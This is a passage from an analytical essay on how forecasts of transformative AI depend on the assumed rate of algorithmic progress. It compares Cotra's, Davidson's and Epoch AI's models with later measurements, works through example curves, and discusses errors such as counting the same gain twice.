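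Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, tested how much the model's output depends on its inputs by substituting forecasts from a 2022 tournament. In it, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and experts had predicted spending on training runs and progress in algorithms. Only 14 to 19 experts answered these questions. The median date for transformative AI was 2036 with Epoch AI's defaults at the time, 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs, and 2052 with the experts'. Growth in spending made the largest difference, closely followed by the baseline rate of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI later revised several inputs, and by early 2024 its default median was 2029.

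The tournament's forecasts of algorithmic progress are a poor substitute for a baseline, though. The question was about efficiency on ImageNet, and some participants gave low answers because they expected nobody to keep working on that measure. One team noted that nobody had submitted an entry to OpenAI's public record of efficiency results. That is a good reason to expect no change in the ImageNet record, but weak evidence about whether the compute needed to train a transformative model is falling. The participants probably wouldn't have accepted the rest of the model either. Asked directly, the superforecasters put the chance of transformative AI by 2070 at about 4 per cent, whereas the model gave 53 per cent when run with their inputs.

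### Davidson's adjustment

In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson notes that most measurements in specific domains show algorithms doubling in efficiency every one to two years. For transformative systems, he followed Cotra in assuming a doubling time of two and a half years, which he called conservative. This is 0.4 to 0.8 times the measured rate of improvement. He estimated that assuming faster improvement would move the date when AI can do all cognitive tasks two to five years earlier.

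He seems to have thought that current progress was faster than the setting implies. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he cited doubling times of 16 and 10 months for ImageNet and suspected that language models were improving even faster. He also wrote, when estimating what happens after full automation, that software was already doubling roughly every year.

The halving time of two and a half years is also only a starting point, because Davidson made progress depend on research spending. He combined the assumed past rate with an estimate of past spending that he called shaky, and inferred that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research produces about 1.25 doublings of efficiency. He expected cumulative spending to grow by about 25 per cent a year once investors recognise the value of advanced AI. Efficiency would then grow by about 31 per cent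 a year (25 × 1.25), and the requirement would halve every 2.2 years. If cumulative spending grew by only 10 per cent a year, the requirement would halve every five and a half years.

The correction for transfer therefore affects his forecast through both the present rate and the estimated return on research. If the past halving time was really 16 months and past spending was the same, each doubling of spending would have produced 2.3 doublings of efficiency, and the future halving time would be about 14 months instead of 2.2 years.

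Davidson's model also lets AI systems take over part of the research, so the curve falls more steeply near the end. The table shows the median halving time across his simulations.

| Time before AI can automate all cognitive tasks | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.9 years |
| 5 years | 2.4 years |
| 2 years | 1.2 years |
| 1 year | 0.2 years |

A forecaster who copied only the two and a half years into a straight-line extrapolation would miss most of the fall in Davidson's forecast.

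Whitfill and colleagues model algorithmic progress as a spillover from investment in compute, so a slowdown in compute also slows algorithmic progress. In Cotra's model, the compute requirement falls at the same rate each year regardless of budgets. The difference matters most in forecasts about a pause or a shortage of chips.

### A worked curve

An illustrative requirement is 10³⁴ FLOP with the methods of 2020. The 16 years to 2036 are 192 months, so a halving time of 16 months gives 12 halvings. Each halving lowers the exponent by 0.301, so 12 lower it by 3.6, and the requirement falls to 10^30.4 FLOP.

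To get a date, we also need to assume a compute budget. Suppose the largest training run used 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and that this grows tenfold every two years, reaching 10³¹ by 2036. In 2020, the gap between the largest run and the requirement is 11 orders of magnitude. Larger runs close it by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year and better methods by 0.226, so it takes 11 / 0.726, or about 15 years, to close.

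| Basis | Halving time | Halvings by 2036 | Requirement in 2036 | Affordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 8 months | 24 | 10^26.8 FLOP | 2031 |
| ImageNet | 16 months | 12 | 10^30.4 | 2035 |
| ImageNet × 0.66 | 24 months | 8 | 10^31.6 | 2036 |
| ImageNet × 0.5 | 32 months | 6 | 10^32.2 | 2037 |

The 8-month case uses Ho and colleagues' central estimate. The third row applies Epoch AI's median multiplier to the ImageNet figure, and the result matches Cotra's two-year halving time.

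The requirements in 2036 differ by a factor of about 260,000, but the dates differ by only about six years, because growth in the largest training run makes up most of the difference. If the largest run grew tenfold only every four years, it would meet the requirement in 2035 with an 8-month halving time and in 2050 with a 32-month halving time. The forecast depends more on the halving time when training runs grow more slowly.

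Davidson's estimate of two to five years looks reasonable. In the example with faster growth, shortening his halving time from 30 months to 16 brings the date forward by two and a half years, and shortening it to 12 months brings the date forward by four years.

### A single value or a distribution

Cotra gave the 2020 requirement a wide probability distribution but gave each anchor a single halving time. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, considered the model overconfident because it used fixed values for algorithmic efficiency and the price of compute instead of distributions that change over time. The variation between Cotra's anchors doesn't answer this criticism, because someone who was certain that the medium-horizon anchor was right would also have to be certain that its requirement halves every two years.

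The Direct Approach gives distributions for both the baseline and the multiplier. If the two are independent and roughly log-normal, the 80 per cent range for their product is about 0.11 to 0.62 orders of magnitude a year, which corresponds to halving times of 32 to 6 months. Only about a fifth of the distribution is slower than Cotra's fastest setting, a halving time of two years.

In the worked example, the median of this distribution gives a date in 2034. The 80 per cent range runs from 2029 to 2037, or from nearly five years before the median to three and a half years after it. Even if the rate is slow, larger budgets alone close the gap by 2042 in this example, while a fast rate can bring the date much closer. Using a single middle value for the rate therefore hides the chance of an early date more than the chance of a late one.

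How long a sampled rate lasts also matters. Each simulation in the Direct Approach draws one rate and keeps it for every year, apart from the slowdown as the total gain nears its limit. This suits uncertainty about a permanent fact, such as how well gains in vision carry over, better than it suits variation between lucky and unlucky years. If a forecaster drew a new, independent rate for each of sixteen years, fast and slow years would largely cancel, and the spread in the average rate would be a quarter as wide. Hobbhahn's suggestion would need both a lasting error in the estimated rate and smaller changes around it from year to year.

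A forecaster must also decide whether the rate and the starting requirement are independent. Cotra linked them, so her anchors with higher compute requirements improve faster. Epoch AI sampled them separately, which allows a simulation to combine a very high requirement with very slow progress. There isn't much evidence for either choice. Linking them shortens the late tail of the forecast, so a forecaster who does so needs a reason to believe that compute requirements fall faster for harder problems.

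### A rate that varies with scale

In these models, an improvement has the same value at every scale. If gains depend on scale, the forecaster has to calculate the requirement using the gain at the size of the training run that would meet it.

Suppose a new method is 10 times as efficient as the methods of 2020 in a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and its advantage grows as C^0.25. A constant gain of 10 would lower the requirement from 10³⁴ to 10³³ FLOP. But the advantage is larger than 10 in a run that big. If the exponent of the new requirement is c, the exponents have to satisfy

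c + 1 + 0.25 × (c − 26) = 34.

The solution is c = 31.6. At that size the method is about 250 times as efficient as the old ones, so assuming a constant gain makes the estimated requirement 25 times too high. If a method's advantage shrank with scale, the same assumption would make the estimate too low.

This calculation works only for a known method whose advantage has been measured at several sizes. For methods not yet invented, a forecaster can at most choose a rate measured near the frontier and widen its distribution, widening it more for targets further from the measured runs. Cotra's shorter halving times for anchors that require more compute have a similar effect to gains that grow with scale, but she based them on the room for improvement in harder problems, not on measurements at different sizes.

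### Counting one gain twice

A forecaster can apply an efficiency gain to either the compute requirement or the compute budget. In the 16-month case, better methods save a factor of 10^3.6 by 2036. Dividing the original requirement of 10³⁴ FLOP by this factor lowers it to 10^30.4 FLOP, and the largest run of 10³¹ FLOP exceeds that by a factor of four. Multiplying the largest run by the gain instead gives 10^34.6 FLOP of effective compute, which exceeds the original requirement by the same factor.

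Doing both, and so comparing 10^34.6 with 10^30.4, is a mistake because it counts every efficiency gain twice. The largest run then seems to exceed the requirement by a factor of more than 16,000, and the date moves from 2035 to 2031. The 8-month case gives the same date because counting every gain twice is equivalent to halving the halving time.

Each of the published models avoids this. Cotra lowers the requirement and compares it with ordinary FLOP. Epoch AI holds the requirement fixed and checks whether

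efficiency gain × spending × FLOP per dollar

exceeds it. Davidson also applies the gain to the budget.

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* describes new ideas in Cotra's model as lowering the training requirement, while *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes the same progress as an increase in effective compute. Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader who combined the falling requirement from one with the rising effective compute from the other would count the progress twice.

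Mismatched base years cause a smaller version of the problem. Epoch AI describes its requirement as the compute needed with 2023 algorithms, but the formula in its specification starts counting gains in 2022. If both are right, the model counts one year of progress twice, a factor of 1.84 at the median rate. Comparing Cotra's 2020 requirement with effective compute measured from 2022 would cause the reverse error, leaving out two years of progress, a factor of 3.4 at the same rate.

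Forecasters can also double-count a gain when two inputs overlap without looking alike. Davidson thought that letting a model think for longer could reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, and included this as a separate adjustment. Anson Ho's best guess of a tenfold gain each year already includes post-training, and so some of the benefit of reasoning models. A forecaster who used both would count that part twice. AI's own contribution to research can also be counted twice. A rate measured when researchers already relied on AI tools includes whatever those tools added, so a forecaster who adds a speed-up from automation should include only the further increase.

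## Comparing the 2020 assumption with later evidence

Forecasters can check Cotra's rate only indirectly, because there is no transformative system to measure. They can compare it with rates researchers have since measured on other tasks, or compare what AI systems can now do with the progress forecasts implied.

Comparing the rate of algorithmic progress on ImageNet with later rates on other tasks can show whether ImageNet was a poor guide to progress elsewhere. But the later rates weren't measured on transformative AI either, so they can't show whether Cotra was right to lengthen the halving times. Comparing AI's capabilities with a forecast gets closer to transformative AI but tests the whole forecast at once. If AI can do more in 2026 than a forecast implied, algorithms may have improved faster than expected, developers may have bought more compute, or the work may have needed less.

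The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. If efficiency grew 3-fold a year from 2020 to 2026, a run of that size is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 methods, which is more than the median of Cotra's human-lifetime anchor (10²⁸). If efficiency grew 1.3-fold a year, the same run is equivalent to only 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Economic growth has not risen tenfold, which is evidence that either the fast rate or the lifetime anchor is wrong, but doesn't show which.

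### The measured rate

The best-known comparison of rates is in Astral Codex Ten. It draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the inputs to Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data. The table gives annual growth factors. The forecast for physical compute is the ratio of the other two forecasts (3.6 divided by 1.3).

| Quantity | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute in the largest runs | 2.8 | 3.6 |
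| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6. Coincidentally, physical compute alone grew that fast in Epoch AI's figures.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the 2020 forecast assumed algorithmic progress of 30 per cent a year, whereas the measured rate was 200 per cent. At the assumed rate, the compute needed for a given result halves every 32 months. At the measured rate, it halves every 7.6 months, or about four times as often. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall in forecast effective compute, and physical compute accounts for the rest. For physical compute, the forecasts of spending and chip prices were close, but Cotra and Davidson had ignored changes in how long training runs last.

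Cotra's decision to lengthen the halving times explains only about three-tenths of the gap between 1.3 and 3.0. If she had used ImageNet's 1.68 unchanged, her estimate would still have been far too low. To get from 1.68 to 3.0, she would have had to assume that efficiency improves about twice as fast for transformative AI as for ImageNet (a transfer multiplier of 2.1).

The 3.0 figure is newer than Cotra's forecast, but much of the evidence behind it probably predates the forecast. It appears to be rounded from the eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues estimated using language models from 2012 to 2023. The comparison therefore mainly shows that language models had been improving faster than ImageNet suggested, partly before 2020, when nobody had measured their improvement. It is weaker evidence about what happened after 2020.

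Crox's date of about 2030 from Davidson's model, which Astral Codex Ten attributes to Epoch AI's numbers, depends on two changes. The first, faster growth in compute and efficiency, moved the date of full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034, which is only about half of the total shift. The second was Crox's judgement that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks, which lowered the model's training requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Crox conceded that the 2.5 per cent was hard to ground in evidence.

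Crox also had to choose an explanation for the 3-fold annual growth in efficiency. He kept Davidson's assumption that each doubling of research input gives 1.25 doublings of efficiency, and raised the growth of research input to 2.4-fold a year, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3. Under these assumptions, efficiency keeps growing 3-fold a year only while research input keeps growing 2.4-fold a year.

### Was ImageNet too easy?

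Astral Codex Ten argues that the ImageNet rate is low because the task is easy and researchers had already found the simple improvements, whereas frontier AI is hard and still has plenty of room to improve. It adds that measured progress varies by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks.

Erdil and Besiroglu's halving times do vary that much, but mostly because of one threshold right next to the record. At their lowest threshold, which is close to AlexNet's level, the halving time is 7.7 months, about half of Hernandez and Brown's 16. Difficulty can't explain this gap, because the two estimates use the same benchmark at nearly the same score. Hernandez and Brown also found no speed-up when they raised their threshold.

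The method seems to matter more than the task. Epoch AI summarises Erdil and Besiroglu's fit to many networks as a halving of the compute needed every nine months, or an efficiency gain of 2.5 times a year. Changing the method while still using ImageNet therefore covers about 70 per cent of the gap between 1.68 and 3.0 on a log scale. The interval around the nine-month estimate, 4 to 25 months, includes 16 months, so chance could explain the difference between the two ImageNet estimates. Even so, it is hard to be confident that the choice of task was the problem.

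A more plausible version of the explanation is that efficiency improves faster before a capability first appears, as Hernandez and Brown suspected. Transformative AI would then still be in the fast phase that their ImageNet measurement missed. But this rests mainly on their guess about Go, so it justifies widening a forecast but not choosing a new rate.

Scale dependence could also explain much of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that growing compute budgets increased the Transformer's measured advantage over LSTMs by 63 per cent a year, but budget growth could not inflate the ImageNet rate.

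Better data is another possible explanation, because the ImageNet networks all learned from the same images, while language model developers could also choose better text. The 12-fold gain from newer text in Patel and Han's experiment works out to about 1.5-fold a year, although they measured it on multiple-choice tests rather than text prediction.

The gap between 1.68 and 3.0 is a factor of 1.8 a year. The change of method would account for a factor of 1.5, scale dependence for 1.6 and better data for 1.5, which multiply to 3.7. So these explanations must overlap, or some of the estimates are too high. Any two of them would be enough to explain the gap, even if the difficulty of the task made no difference.

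Finally, estimates of progress don't always use the same unit. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 estimate of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei started from the same 1.68, which he described as his team's result, and said that it had probably risen since and that it left out efficiency and hardware. Byrnes suspects that estimates like this count some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, but problems connecting them reduce the share of capacity it can use from 60 to 40 per cent. If engineers then restore the 60 per cent, the company might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, although from the outside it just has more compute. Amodei's 4 is not a fair test of Cotra's 1.3, because hers refers to the number of operations needed.

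### How much of the gain counts against Cotra

Cotra described the steady part of algorithmic progress as "iteratively improving architectures and learning algorithms". Byrnes has estimated almost exactly this quantity, excluding the Transformer itself. He allows a factor of up to 3 for mixture of experts, less than 1.5 for five changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2 for newer techniques that they did not test. Multiplying these factors gives at most a ninefold gain since 2018, or roughly 30 per cent a year, the same as Cotra's rate.

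Cotra may have been about right on that definition. But Byrnes offers these numbers as impressions, and the factor of 2 is a guess. A forecaster also needs a broader definition, one that counts any reduction in the compute needed to train a transformative model, including reductions from better training text.

Only some parts of the 3.0 can lower a requirement stated in 2020 methods. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers is excluded because developers had already made it. Better data can lower the requirement, as can the Chinchilla correction of 2022 if developers would otherwise have followed the older rule. As an illustration, we can use Byrnes's 1.3 for new algorithms and 1.63 for the growing advantage over LSTMs, then assign the remaining factor of 1.42 to data and everything else. Leaving out the 1.63 gives 1.3 × 1.42, or 1.85 a year, which halves the requirement about every 13.5 months.

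The next table shows how long effective compute would take to rise by twelve orders of magnitude, the figure Astral Codex Ten uses, under different combinations of rates.

| Physical compute | Algorithms | Effective compute | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 (forecast) | 1.3 (forecast) | 3.6 | 22 |
| 3.6 (Epoch AI) | 1.3 (forecast) | 4.7 | 18 |
| 3.6 (Epoch AI) | 1.85 (illustration) | 6.7 | 15 |
| 3.6 (Epoch AI) | 3.0 (Epoch AI) | 10.7 | 12 |

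Even if Cotra's rate for algorithms was right, faster growth in physical compute would have shortened the wait for transformative AI by about four years. A faster rate for algorithms could shorten it by up to six more. In the illustration, scale dependence accounts for about half of those six years, so Cotra's rate would still be too slow, but by less than the comparison of 1.3 with 3.0 suggests.

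Astral Codex Ten also claims that correcting the algorithmic rate alone would have brought the forecast very close to current views. But in Cotra's model, a forecaster would have to change the limits on total improvement too. The compute requirement for a brain-sized network with a medium horizon can fall only a thousandfold by 2100. If it fell by a factor of 3.0 a year from 2020, it would reach that limit in 2026, and the faster rate would make no difference afterwards.

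### Early doubts about the rate

Several people questioned the rate before the newer measurements came out. Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, argued that Cotra's model mostly amounted to assuming that Moore's law would continue. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints, nostalgebraist added, almost as an aside, that the algorithmic forecast rested on a single paper about ImageNet classifiers. The blogger praised Cotra for admitting how little time she had spent on the forecast, but complained that "she spent time on the wrong things". Nostalgebraist correctly identified the weak input but did not say whether the rate was too fast or too slow, and advised trusting all of the model's results less.

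Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected to treating progress as a rate. He expected a new paradigm that no efficiency factor could represent, just as none could represent the change between 1900, when engineers could not build an aeroplane, and 1920, when they could. Astral Codex Ten finds no such shift by 2026. Models began to reason for longer before answering around 2024, and time horizons began to grow faster, but in its view this change was too small to explain much of the model's error. It credits Yudkowsky's separate argument that people would look hard for a new paradigm if the current one was going to take until the 2050s, so transformative AI was likely to arrive earlier either way.

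Hobbhahn proposed a faster rate in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022). He thought Transformers were improving faster than vision models and that Cotra had left out AI's own contribution to research. He also wanted to count better AI chips, compilers and software libraries toward this rate, though many of these make operations cheaper without reducing their number and so belong in the price of computation. Together with several other changes, including the assumption that a transformative model would need less compute than a brain, his best guess moved the median in Cotra's model from about 2052 to 2036.

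*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) gives another set of forecasts from the same year. It puts the tournament's answers into Cotra's model instead of Epoch AI's. The table compares the rates.

| Source | Halving time | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (ImageNet only) | 1.6 years | 1.5 |
| Hobbhahn, best guess, 2022 | 1.3 to 1.6 years | 1.5 to 1.7 |
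| Hobbhahn, aggressive case, 2022 | 1 to 1.3 years | 1.7 to 2.0 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 (ImageNet only) | 0.75 years | 2.5 |
| Epoch AI's figure in the report card | 0.63 years | 3.0 |

Hobbhahn was right about the direction, but even his aggressive case was only 2.0. His best guess roughly cancels Cotra's adjustment and returns to the ImageNet rate. It was easier to arrive at 3.0 from a new measurement than by arguing about how far to adjust a single earlier one.

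Hobbhahn called for a probability distribution, which would have helped. The distribution that Epoch AI later used in its Direct Approach gives about a one in five chance of progress at least as fast as 3.0 a year, even after the correction for transfer. Cotra's single values did not allow for that possibility, and Astral Codex Ten reports that her model gave timelines as short as today's median less than a 10 per cent chance.

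Algorithmic progress was the only input that the superforecasters expected to change faster than Cotra did, and it made little difference. Using their median answers, Hadshar found that the date by which the required compute would more likely than not be available moved from about 2050 to about 2090. They expected the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years instead of 2.5, and spending on the largest training run to double every 8.4 years instead of 2.5. By 2023, the largest run had cost more than the $35 million they had forecast for 2024.

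Hadshar also tried to allow for imperfect transfer. Hadshar guessed that Cotra had lengthened a halving time of 14 months to 24, a factor of 1.7, and so lengthened the superforecasters' halving time from 1.6 years to 2.7. This barely changed the results, probably because seventy years is long enough for either rate to reach the limits on total improvement. The rate matters much more if the crossing comes soon.

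Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022, apparently without assuming faster algorithmic progress, since Hadshar still gives her halving times as 2 to 3.5 years after the update. Hadshar lists changes that together make computation 6 to 14 times cheaper. Newer chips were two to three times as powerful, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price Cotra had used, and developers were using about half of a chip's capacity instead of a third. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, these changes equal at most two years of growth, so other judgments must account for most of the ten-year shift.

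Hobbhahn also kept revising his views, and by December 2023 his median was 2030 or earlier. He had dropped his belief that hardware progress would slow, the only disagreement that had made his forecast later.

### Forecasts of capabilities

The other way to check a forecast is to look at what AI systems can do. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Mostly, only the leaders of AI companies overestimated it, and only slightly.

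| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32 per cent by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94 per cent by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23 per cent by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53 per cent by the end of 2025 |
| Software tasks completed 80 per cent of the time | 3 hours long by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
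| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Both of Todd's forecasts in the table were higher than most people's. The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

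We can't derive a corrected halving time from these misses. Todd was scoring forecasts mostly from 2024 and 2025, and the systems had improved because of reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better software around the model, as well as more efficient training. Todd blames the errors partly on uncertainty over whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last. Many of the forecasts were halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread low scores. On the kind of curve that benchmarks tend to follow, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20, so a model with a very low score may be only a few steps from a high one.

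Other forecasts did better. Epoch AI looked at predictions for 2025 and found the median forecast about right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, and fairly close on tests of computer use and software engineering. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, forecasters were 20 percentage points too low, and some had stressed how hard the test was instead of extending the trend. The FrontierMath misses that Todd reports are for a later date than the forecasts that were about right.

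Cotra has, by her own account, made the same kind of mistake again. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits her forecast from January of that year, when the best model could complete about five-hour software tasks half the time. She expected that length to reach 24 hours by December. In February, METR, where she now works, estimated it at about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, then corrected this in early March to about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. By then she was guessing that it would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

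The January forecast used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, from the trend since 2019. The trend since 2024 would have given about 43 hours, and the trend in 2025 alone about 54. Cotra concluded that she should have relied on the latest year instead of the previous seven. That might not be a good general rule, because one year of data is noisy, but a long average lags whenever progress speeds up. The ImageNet rate was also an average over about seven years. In the same post, Cotra put the chance that AI research would be fully automated in 2026 at around 10 per cent, and thought it much more likely within three to five years.

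Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Benchmark scores are years ahead of forecasts, but economic growth, which defines transformative AI, has hardly changed. That could mean that the training requirement is still far away, or that people are slow to use what AI can already do. A halving time accounts only for the first possibility.
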